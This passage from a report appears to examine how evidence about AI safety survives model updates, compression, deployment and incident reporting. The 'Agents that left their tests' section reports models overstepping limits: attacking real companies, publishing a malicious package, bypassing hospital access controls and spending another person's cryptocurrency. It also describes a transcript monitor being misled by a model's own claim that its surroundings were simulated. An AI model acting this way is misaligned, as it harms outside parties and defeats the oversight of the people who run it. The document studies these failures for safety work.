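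A model's behaviour can also change when its weights stay the same. While a language model writes, it keeps intermediate results in a cache, which operators can compress to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives refusal rates for several models on 320 harmful requests. Gemma-2-9B refused 72.2 percent of them with the cache at 8 bits, almost the same as without compression, but 13.4 percent at 2 bits.

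### Which changes void which evidence

No published scheme seems to match each kind of change with the evidence it invalidates. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and found that 105 were mainly about behaviour but only 14 about whether evidence stays valid over time. They expect agents to drift as updates arrive and memory and workflows change, and call for refreshing the evidence after deployment.

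Evidence usually survives a change if the argument for it did not rely on what changed. New weights invalidate the office agent's measured leak rate and any bound that BEAVER calculated, but not the gate's proof. Adding a line to the agent's standing instructions has nearly the same effect, because it can change the probability of every token, and BEAVER's bounds hold only for one exact prompt. By contrast, a proof about a small classifier still holds for any new input within its stated set.

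Memory is a difficult case because it changes without anyone deciding to change it. If the agent was tested in March and keeps notes on past jobs, its prompt in June contains three months of material that the testers never saw, some of which may come from outsiders. The company can reduce this difference between testing and use by clearing the memory at fixed intervals, or by testing the agent with memories copied from real use.

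If a new chat tool bypasses the mail gate, the gate's guarantee no longer holds. The staff list and the list of labelled files change every week, so they also need checking.

For rare failures, old statistics are surprisingly little help with a new version. The new leak rate is at most

old leak rate + share of requests on which only the new version leaks

Suppose 6,000 requests without a leak had shown that the old version's leak rate was below 0.05 percent. Showing that the update adds no more than another 0.05 percent takes about 6,000 more requests without a new leak. Testing the new version from scratch against the combined limit of 0.1 percent takes only 3,000. The company saves mostly on labour, as in the invented record for the office agent.

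A repeat test should use new requests. If engineers used the old requests to find and fix leaks, finding no leaks when those requests are run again shows only that the fixes worked on them. The agent may still leak as often as before on other requests.

All of this assumes that somebody notices the change. A company that rents its model may not hear about every adjustment the supplier makes, and a model's behaviour can drift in operation even when nobody deliberately changes anything. Medical device makers in the United States can have certain changes approved in advance, which at least requires them to list those changes.

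### Reusing an earlier proof

When a small network changes, proof tools can reuse some of the work done to verify the original. A branch-and-bound tool splits the problem repeatedly, and these splits form a tree. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that keeps this tree and uses it to verify the updated network.

In the worked example for IVAN, the original proof took nine bounding calculations. Four gave bounds that were too loose and led to splits, and the other five succeeded. When IVAN verifies the updated network, it can start with the five pieces from the successful calculations. It also removes splits that had helped little the first time, which leaves three calculations. This is sound because the pieces still cover every input, whatever the new weights are, and IVAN reuses only the splits from the old proof and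 recalculates every bound.

The old tree remains useful as long as the changes are small compared with the proof's safety margin. Suppose a network's output has to stay above zero, the proof shows that it stays above m, and the signals entering the last layer never exceed a length of η. If the last layer's weights change by at most δ, the output moves by at most δη, so the same tree still works when

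δ ≤ m/η

With m = 0.5 and η = 20, the weights can move by 0.025. Ugare and colleagues prove a condition of this form. Larger changes have no such guarantee, and for these they measured IVAN's speed. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than starting again. A figure below 1 means it was slower.

| Image classifier | Neurons | Weights rounded to 16 bits | Rounded to 8 bits | Random changes of 2% | Random changes of 10% |
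|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 |
| Objects, standard | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| Objects, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 0.96 |
| Objects, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.05 |

Reusing the tree from the original network's verification made verification 2.4 times faster on average for image classifiers with rounded weights, and 3.8 times faster for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, the time fell from 76 seconds to under 2. Savings were largest on properties that were hard to verify. After random changes of 10 percent, however, reusing the tree mostly hindered verification.

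A 2.4-fold speedup helps only modestly, since verifying twelve monthly updates would still take as much computation as five full proofs. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a similar tool built on Reluplex, which is also faster in most cases as long as the changes are not large.

Another approach is to do the extra work in advance. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes verifying a network in which each weight is a range instead of a single number. An update that keeps every weight within its range then needs no new proof. Wider ranges allow bigger updates but give looser bounds, which may make the property impossible to prove.

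When the requirement changes but the network stays the same, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) proposes saving the combinations of splits that an earlier run ruled out and reusing them if engineers have narrowed the inputs or tightened the requirement. All these methods apply only to networks that proof tools can already handle, which excludes the office agent's language model.

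### Showing which model ran

Before applying old evidence to a running system, people need to know that the system is the one that was tested. The basic tool for checking this is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same fingerprint. If the testers publish the fingerprint of the model they examined, anyone with a copy of the model file can check whether it matches.

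The fingerprint should cover the weights, the system prompt, the cache and sampling settings, the list of tools and the version of the software that runs the model. Gemma's refusals fell sharply when its cache was compressed to 2 bits, a change that a hash of the weights would not have detected. A hash shows only that something changed, so it can't be used to distinguish a harmless change from a disastrous one.

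Customers who rent access to a model can't hash the model file to check its fingerprint, because they don't have the file. The supplier could publish the correct fingerprint but answer requests with a cheaper model. Attestation is meant to show that the model with the published fingerprint is the one that ran.

#### Proofs of training data

Outsiders may also want to know how a model was trained. If a developer says that it filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured is relevant only if the filtering happened. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a "proof of training data", a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that certain data produced certain weights.

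The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, which contains the data, the code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at regular intervals). It commits to these records so that it can't alter them later. It also commits in advance to the random seed that sets the order of the data, so that it can't choose a convenient order. The verifier then picks some stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training there and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. They should match except for small rounding differences between machines.

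Because repeating the whole training run would take far too much computation, Choi and colleagues added a test that needs less. A model briefly memorizes the text it was just trained on, so at each checkpoint it should predict the latest batch of training text a little better than text it hasn't seen yet. This advantage is missing for documents that the developer claims to have used but skipped. In experiments with small language models, the group's checks caught a wide range of forgeries, including all the attacks known from earlier work on proving that a training run took place.

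Small forgeries are much harder to catch by repeating stretches of training. If 1 percent of the stretches are false, the verifier has to repeat about 300 at random for a 95 percent chance of catching one, by the same formula as for failure-free tests. A developer who secretly adds documents to one stretch out of 1,000 has a 95 percent chance of escaping a check of 50 stretches. The verifier also has to see the training data, which many developers would refuse to show.

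#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. For each output, the developer then produces a proof that the committed weights give that output for the customer's prompt, without revealing anything about the weights to the customer. Software translates the network's arithmetic into a large system of equations, and the verifier checks them at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

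Such a proof is quick to check but very slow to make. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, roughly a thousand times as long as the run itself, which takes about a second or less. Proving training is even harder. Kaizen, another 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image classifier with only 10 million weights, although the verifier could check the result in 130 milliseconds. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Even if provers are now many times faster, it would be practical for a company to prove an occasional disputed answer, but not every email its agent writes.

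#### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware adds far less computing overhead. Some processors contain a secret key from the factory and a protected area designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. When software and weights load into this area, the processor hashes them and signs the hash. A customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one the testers published. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, this protection slowed typical language model requests by less than 7 percent and barely slowed large models.

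In return, the customer has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. The TEE.fail attack, demonstrated in October 2025, extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost under $1,000 and was attached to the server's memory. Someone with such keys can sign false reports. This weakness is serious because the developer under inspection often owns the building where the machine is kept. Seals, cameras and surprise visits may therefore matter as much as the cryptography.

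Even perfect attestation establishes only which model ran, on what, and with which settings. Attesting an agent that leaks files does not make it leak them less often. Attestation does connect earlier test results to the model now in use. If testers found that the model with a certain fingerprint leaks files in fewer than one in a thousand requests, the signed report shows that the same model is answering now. The conclusion that it still leaks this rarely also depends on the test, the oracle and how similar today's requests are to the test requests.

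### From one stage to the next

The table applies all this to the stages of a system's life, with the office agent in mind.

| Transition | What can carry over | What people must check again | What no current method covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection to training | Searches of the dataset for banned files | That the run used this dataset | Ruling out a few extra documents in a very large run without repeating all of it |
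| Training to pre-release testing | The record of the run | The behaviour of the finished weights | Predicting a large model's rare failures from its training record |
| Testing to deployment | Test results, if the weights, settings and tools all match | Every compressed copy, and any new prompt or cache setting | Proving every answer of a large model affordably without trusting hardware |
| Deployment to later operation | The gate's proof, while its assumptions hold | The agent's memory, the mix of requests, and the staff and file lists | A bound on leaks that stays valid as memory and surroundings change |
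| Operation to update | The specification, the test set-up and, for small networks, the old proof as a guide | The leak rate, the oracle and any bounds on the model's answers | Transferring a bound on rare failures to a fine-tuned language model |
| Publication of weights to changes by others | The original's fingerprint, and perhaps some resistance from filtered data | Each changed copy | A guaranteed minimum effort to remove a safeguard |
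| Operation to retirement | Archived fingerprints and test records | That the agent's passwords and access no longer work | Proving that nobody has kept a copy of the weights |

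## What the record of deployed systems shows

Once a system is in use, people can count what goes wrong with real requests, surroundings and attackers. They don't have to argue that invented tests resemble future use or worry that the model has recognised a test. But they can count harm only once the system is able to cause it, so a record of use can't justify a first release and comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. The record also includes only what somebody notices and reports. A rival that receives the office agent's price list, for example, has no reason to report the leak.

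Driving is the best-measured case, because crashes are hard to hide and officials have counted those of human drivers for decades.

### How many miles it takes

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

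A real fleet will have some deaths, so it needs more miles. If H is the human rate per mile and the fleet's true rate is lower by a fraction A, the distance needed to show an improvement is about

n = 6.2 × (1 − A) / (A² × H)

The 6.2 gives 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
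| Miles without an event to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to detect a 20 percent improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Detecting a 5 percent improvement in deaths would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the same hundred cars.

These figures are too pessimistic for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers, and the formula fails for such a fleet. For 90 percent fewer deaths it gives about 70 million miles, which is impossible, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out that such calculations use a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. An exact calculation for 80 percent fewer deaths gives about 580 million miles, a twentieth of the distance needed for a 20 percent improvement.

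Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety by test-driving before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that an accurate measurement may have to wait until a great many driverless cars are on the road, which is roughly what happened.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human rates come from local police reports and traffic data, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The counts below are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rates.

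| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

Injuries and airbag deployments are common enough to judge well. Serious injuries are just about common enough, because the reduction is so large. Deaths alone are still too rare, so Waymo doesn't report them separately.

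Dividing the record by city makes it less informative. In Atlanta, Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes, which counts as a 100 percent reduction. But human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have none about 15 percent of the time.

The human baseline is open to argument. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls to about 700 and the reduction to a still large 74 percent. Another objection is that the baseline includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo partly answers this by citing a study conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models and 92 percent fewer than all human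 drivers. Nobody has good data on how many miles sober people drive, so the comparison with sober drivers remains open.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 driverless crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, over about 50 million miles, which is 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. For injury crashes, the overall reduction was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

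*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports, which doesn't require mileage data. The mix doesn't measure crash rates, though, and it is easy to misread. Front-to-rear collisions make up 48 percent of Waymo's injury crashes and about 17 percent of human drivers', but Waymo has only about half as many per mile as human drivers do. Waymo's share is higher because its rate of other injury crashes is even further below the human rate.

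All these figures also pool many versions of Waymo's software. By Kalra and Paddock's method, Waymo would need about 55 million miles of driving to detect that a new version had raised the rate of injury crashes by 50%. That is a fifth of its total mileage without a human driver. Detecting the same increase in serious-injury crashes would take about 3.4 billion miles. Waymo therefore has to judge each version by other evidence before release, and it uses the crash record afterwards to check whether its method of judging works.

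### Agents that left their tests

General-purpose models have no comparable record. Most of the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened while developers were training or testing agents, which then reached other people's systems. These incidents help show which assumption behind a test was wrong.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. They said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

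OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The table lists two of these cases alongside Anthropic's four.

| Case | Test environment | Specification or oracle | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | Internet open by mistake | No stated limits on targets | Explained away signs that the internet was real |
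| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company | Internet open by mistake | No stated limits on targets | Knew the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
| An Anthropic research model entered an outside system | Internet open by mistake | No stated limits on targets | Took the internet for a replica, then stopped on realising its error |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems | Internet open by mistake, and no working way to abort | No stated limits on targets | Treated the systems as part of the exercise |
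| An OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital data | Live internet access | An automated grader marked some of the answers correct | Questioned whether this was ethical, then bypassed the access controls |
| An OpenAI model paid with someone else's cryptocurrency | Live internet access | Unclear whether the task forbade it | Decided that the money was "effectively abandoned" |

The model's judgement failed in every row, although a sealed environment would have prevented the harm. When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, it regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its mind, because the earlier diagnosis relied too much on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

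Experiments supported the change. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A separate case in British government tests supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and it still took unauthorised actions. Isolation is a good remedy for test environments, but an office agent that has to send email can't do its job if it is isolated.

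Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed the problem. None of its cybersecurity exercises had mixed realistic and artificial clues in a task with no permitted solution. When the company built such a test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent. An automated tester was trying to provoke harm, and the models were right when they concluded that the setting was simulated, so these rates don't estimate behaviour in ordinary use.

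An earlier decision may have made matters worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for respecting boundaries. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between runs, and the tests were too imprecise to show whether it mattered. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

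### Watching the assumptions

Developers don't have to wait for harm to learn that an assumption has failed. A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to one claim in the argument for a system's safety. People set a threshold in advance, and crossing it means that the claim is false or needs fresh evidence, even if nothing bad has happened. The office agent's owner might choose these, with invented thresholds:

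| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The mail gate is the agent's only way to send files out | Outgoing transfers that are missing from the gate's log | 0 |
| The oracle misses at most one leak in ten | Share of planted leaks that it misses each month | 10% |
| The tests covered what staff ask for | Share of requests of a kind that the tests left out | 1% |
| Staff read the alerts | Share of planted bad messages that they approve | 5% |

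A single unlogged transfer disproves the first claim on the day it happens, whereas an ordinary leak might stay hidden for months. The percentages need more care because, if the company plants only 20 leaks a month, an oracle that misses 20 percent on average will still stay within the 10 percent threshold about one month in five.

Waymo's crash comparisons provide a similar check on a whole safety argument, but they reveal problems only after crashes have happened. Hard braking or near misses would give earlier warning if their rates rise and fall with the rate of the crashes that matter.

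### Checks that run alongside the system

A runtime check examines a system's actions as they happen or soon afterwards. Besides its false-alarm rate, people can measure its detection rate (the share of harmful events it flags), its delay (the time from an event to the alarm), and its coverage (the share of activity it monitors). If a check monitors 80 percent of the office agent's activity, flags 90 percent of the leaks in that activity, and acts before the message leaves in 70 percent of the flagged cases, it stops about half of all leaks (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7).

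Anthropic ran several of its existing checks on the records of three incidents. None of the checks had been active during the incidents. The table gives the share of the model's turns or actions that each check would have flagged or blocked.

| Check | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block cyberattacks | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Classifier that reviews each action before it runs | 66% | 55% | 7% |
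| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% | About 50% | Caught, but probably only because the model had noted the harm |

The cyberattack classifiers look the most effective, since one flagged turn is enough to end a session. But they would have stopped these exercises at the outset, because hacking was the assignment. Testers therefore switch the classifiers off for this kind of work, where false alarms make them unusable despite their high detection rate.

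According to Anthropic, the action classifier would have caught two of the three incidents. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 9 to 99 percent. The monitor's failure on Mythos 5 is more informative because the researchers found the cause. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the share of actions flagged rose from 1 percent to about 50 percent. Anthropic has newer blocking monitors that reliably catch these behaviours, but it built them after the first incidents came to light.

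False alarms matter less when computers can sort them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. A person reading one flagged transcript per minute would have needed about 77 working years to review them all.

Gaps in coverage and late detection were the worse problems in 2026. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access, so it did not find an incident from January until August. OpenAI did not find the June 26 cryptocurrency payment until September. It has since extended monitoring to all its evaluation traffic and all its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.

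*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, presents a hopeful view of monitoring. None of the agents in it effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if developers had applied it. But an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in a catalogue, so the record can't show that such agents don't exist.

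### Counts without a denominator

A count of incidents gives no rate until someone divides it by the amount of use. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, separate three things that a count mixes together:

reported incidents = incidents per unit of use × amount of use × share reported

If reports double in a year, the system may have become twice as dangerous, people may be using it twice as much, or journalists may have become more interested. Similarly, OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's four don't show whose agents are safer, because the companies had different amounts of agent activity, searched in different ways and probably used different severity thresholds.

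The share of incidents reported can depend on public pressure. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it (Fortune, 2026). The company said that the case resembled others it had already shared and that the industry lacked a standard for disclosure. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company released its first reports under a new disclosure framework in September. A plot of incidents by publication date would show a surge that autumn, although most of the cases dated from May or June.

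Choosing the denominator is difficult too. Anthropic's first search of 141,000 transcripts found three incidents involving six runs of a model, or one run in 23,500. Including the fourth incident and the wider search gives seven runs in 481 million, or one in 69 million. Most of the transcripts in the wider search probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone, so the second figure far understates the risk. A better denominator would be the number of exercises with an open connection and no permitted solution, which is likely to be much smaller than either total.

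Driverless cars show how much good exposure data helps. Abraham and colleagues took 75 incidents from media reports over more than ten years and compared them with the collision reports that California requires. The media reports arrived 170 days late on average, and 57 percent of months had no incident. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular tools, which is a very rough guide to how often fraudsters use them. They concluded that statistical models can't estimate the risk from such data, and proposed that expert panels assign each kind of harm to a broad phase, such as "rare" or "rapidly expanding". This seems a sensible stopgap, though the phases are too coarse for comparing two products.

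Even mandatory reporting can leave out the data needed to calculate a failure rate. IIHS points out that American rules require companies to report driverless crashes but not driverless miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its mileage. IIHS found ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, but outsiders can't tell whether that record is good or bad without knowing how many miles its cars drove.

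Incident-reporting laws for AI will have the same gap unless they ask for more than incidents. For agents, a useful report would need to record:

- the number of tasks or actions in the period, divided by what the agent could reach, such as the internet, payments or private files
- the version of the model, its settings and its tools
- the dates on which the incident happened, the developer found it and the public learned of it
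- the share of activity that the developer monitored, and how often the monitor catches planted incidents
- the severity, on a scale that all developers share

These entries would let outsiders calculate an incident rate and roughly correct it for incidents the developer missed. If monitors saw half of all activity and caught 80 percent of planted incidents, 20 known cases would suggest about 50 in total, assuming the unmonitored half was no different. Finding the cause of an incident requires more detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. An office agent's logs would contain the company's confidential mail, so someone has to decide who may read them.

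## Surveys and user studies of verification

Researchers need evidence about people to learn whether a manager can write down a rule correctly, or whether an inspector knows what a proof leaves out, because crash records and incident reports measure only what AI systems do. So far, researchers have mostly collected specialists' opinions.

### What specialists think is worth doing

In June 2026 Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of specialists in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of software. They asked how important and tractable various applications to AI safety are. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the survey aimed to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. That infrastructure includes the software that runs many customers' requests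 on the same processor, where a fault could expose one customer's text to another. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build such software with machine-checked proofs.

These specialists can probably judge tractability better than importance, because they know how much work a proof takes but not necessarily how AI systems fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on AI risk had the same difficulty, since experts are scarce and expensive, and few know both AI development and the area where the harm would occur. Some participants wanted to find out whether language models could stand in for the experts, while others worried that nobody had validated this. Language models would be poor substitutes for people in usability studies, since a simulated manager may not misread a certificate the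 way real managers do.

Opinions about tractability also go out of date quickly. Anyone surveyed in June 2026 answered before Claude's proofs about 123 libraries, which Smith reported in October. By November, Keles found that people had moved from asking how to prove a given property to asking what they still couldn't prove.

The wording of the question matters too. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) defined importance as the likelihood that research in an area would significantly reduce harm from AI, and tractability as whether $10 million could buy significant progress. They asked 53 experts from universities, industry and civil society to rate research areas from a list of 105 on a scale of 1 to 5, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew.

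That instruction reduces uninformed guesses but leaves fewer ratings per area. If each expert had rated ten areas, the average area would have had five ratings. With a typical spread of one point between experts, the 95 percent interval around an average of five ratings is about 1.2 points either way, so much of the ranking could be noise. The instruction also means that the people who rate an area tend to work in it, and most people consider their own field important.

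*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. One reason it gives is that AI agents may act in ways people can't fully monitor. Another is that AI that writes code could make verification practical for engineers who couldn't use the tools before. The ranking doesn't show how much the priorities differ in importance, and the claim about engineers is a testable forecast.

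*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) put 30 questions to 130 prominent experts, including three Turing Award winners, to mark the 25th anniversary of a formal-methods conference. These experts understand the methods better than almost anyone, but they are also the people for whom the methods worked. Engineers who tried a proof assistant for a month and gave up would be more informative about usability, but a survey of prominent experts leaves them out.

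### Scoring robots from 0 to 5

Farrell and colleagues report on a five-day workshop in June 2024, where 30 participants discussed 11 case studies of autonomous systems and scored them from 0 to 5 to help engineers choose verification methods. Scoring the systems is sensible because they differ so much. One suggests diagnoses in a hospital emergency department by following rules that doctors wrote, so people can examine the rules directly. Another, an underwater vehicle, follows pipes through unpredictable currents and uses neural networks to interpret its sonar, so verifying it requires simulation and monitoring as well as proof.

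The scores are subjective, however. One person's 3 may be another's 4, and that difference could change which method looks best. Discussion beforehand can make scores agree more closely without making them more accurate. Participants could instead score each system independently before they talk, and publish the spread as well as the average.

The group was also narrow, since only one of the 27 participants besides the organisers listed a company as their affiliation, and none listed a regulator. Machine learning was not central in eight of the 11 systems, so the scores offer little guidance for an office agent built on a language model.

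Users of a household robot at the University of Hertfordshire can define new behaviours, and researchers provided tools to verify what the users entered. The case is especially interesting for usability because it is one of the few in which ordinary people write part of the specification. The evidence listed for it concerns the rules themselves and doesn't establish whether the users got the behaviour they wanted.

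### A trial of third-party assurance

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, come closer to testing a method in use. They borrow the term "assurance" from accounting and use it to mean examining both an AI system's outcomes and how people built it, throughout the system's life. They define an audit more narrowly, as an examination of outcomes, usually after release.

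One kit for assessing AI systems has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for everyone from executives to the people a system affects, a rubric for grading the system against best practice, and a template for the final report. Its designers tried it on two real systems, one that tags business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience of assurance, auditing or governance.

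Kim and colleagues found early signs that the kit is usable and reveals problems specific to each system. They also found two practical difficulties. Assessors need freedom to adapt the process to the organisation, and the timing of the assessment matters because faults are usually easier to fix early. For example, an assessor who visits the office agent's owner before release can still get the rule about pasted text changed, but three months later staff may have organised their work around the agent as it is.

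The trial is weak evidence of usability because the kit's designers carried it out. They already knew what each question was meant to find out, so they couldn't discover which instructions would confuse a stranger. The six outside experts judged how usable the kit seemed but didn't carry out an assessment with it. Even if all six had approved and were a random sample of such experts, the true approval rate could be as low as 61 percent at 95 percent confidence.

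The kit's effectiveness is even harder to establish. Kim and colleagues define effectiveness as a causal link between using a method and getting the desired result, such as finding faults. Showing that link requires a comparison, for instance with equally skilled assessors who spend the same number of hours without the kit. Otherwise the assessors' skill could explain everything they found. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies. Most competing frameworks have no evidence of usability.

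### People at work with specifications and proofs

Experiments that measure performance are less encouraging than the surveys. In 2023 Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, to judge whether written specifications would keep a robot from harm and let it complete its task in a simulated game of capture the flag. On average they were right 45 percent of the time. Putting the formulas into plainer English made no clear difference.

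Participants tended to approve specifications, so they judged valid ones more accurately than faulty ones. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, and those familiar with formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. A quick review of a specification by a company's in-house expert may therefore provide very little protection.

Writing formulas is also hard. Ben Greenman and colleagues at Brown University studied how students and researchers misunderstand temporal logic, the notation used for the office agent's rule. One recurring mistake was to leave out "always". Without it, the formula for the agent's rule would apply only to the first step, so an agent that opened its mail at step one and sent a confidential file to a rival at step two would satisfy the formula.

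In 2004 Colin Snook and Rachel Harrison compared how well people understood a formal specification and the Java program that implemented it, and found little difference. People who struggle with a formula might struggle just as much with the code of an ordinary test, so a fair study of formal notation needs a comparison group.

A study with a comparison group can still be inconclusive if the groups differ from the start. In a 2002 experiment by Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson, 20 student teams each wrote a program to schedule lifts, and the teams that used formal analysis produced far more correct programs. But those students had extra training, and critics argued that differences between the groups could explain some of the result.

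There is less evidence about proof assistants. Talia Ringer and colleagues recorded a small group of intermediate and expert users of Coq, since renamed Rocq, for a month. They reconstructed hundreds of work sessions, including how users repaired failed proofs and changed their specifications. Recordings are much better evidence than recollections, but these can't show how often a beginner would succeed. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a formal-methods specialist describes using a group of AI agents to build verified software, with metered costs and a log of errors, and concludes that verification at this speed has become essential to productivity. This is also observed performance, but from one person, who doesn't claim that others would get the same results.

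Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of people using neural network verifiers, and the competitions only test the tools as used by their own developers.

Even in the experiments with people, the researchers supply the requirement, so participants skip the difficult work of writing one. The title of Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* suggests that companies often have no comparable requirement to provide.

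### What readers think a certificate covers

There is almost no direct evidence about how people interpret AI safety certificates, but they have misread similar assurances for years. The padlock in a web browser meant only that the connection to a site was secure, and nearly all phishing sites had one. When Google tested the icon in 2021, only 11 percent of participants understood exactly what it meant. Google replaced it in Chrome two years later.

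Readers also often misunderstand statistical results, even when they are professionals. In 2014 Rink Hoekstra and colleagues showed 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology six false statements about a confidence interval. On average, both groups accepted more than three. The researchers hardly outperformed the students, and those who said they had more experience with statistics did no better. Without help, a manager who reads that a leak rate is below one in a thousand "with 95 percent confidence" is unlikely to interpret the claim any better.

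A proof certificate requires more of its reader. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what a proof depends on: a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions, and a match between what the proof is about and the deployed system. For the simple mail gate that checks attachments, a manager should be able to answer a question about each item.

| What the proof depends on | Question | Correct answer |
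|---|---|---|
| Property | Does it cover a confidential paragraph pasted into an email? | No, only attached files |
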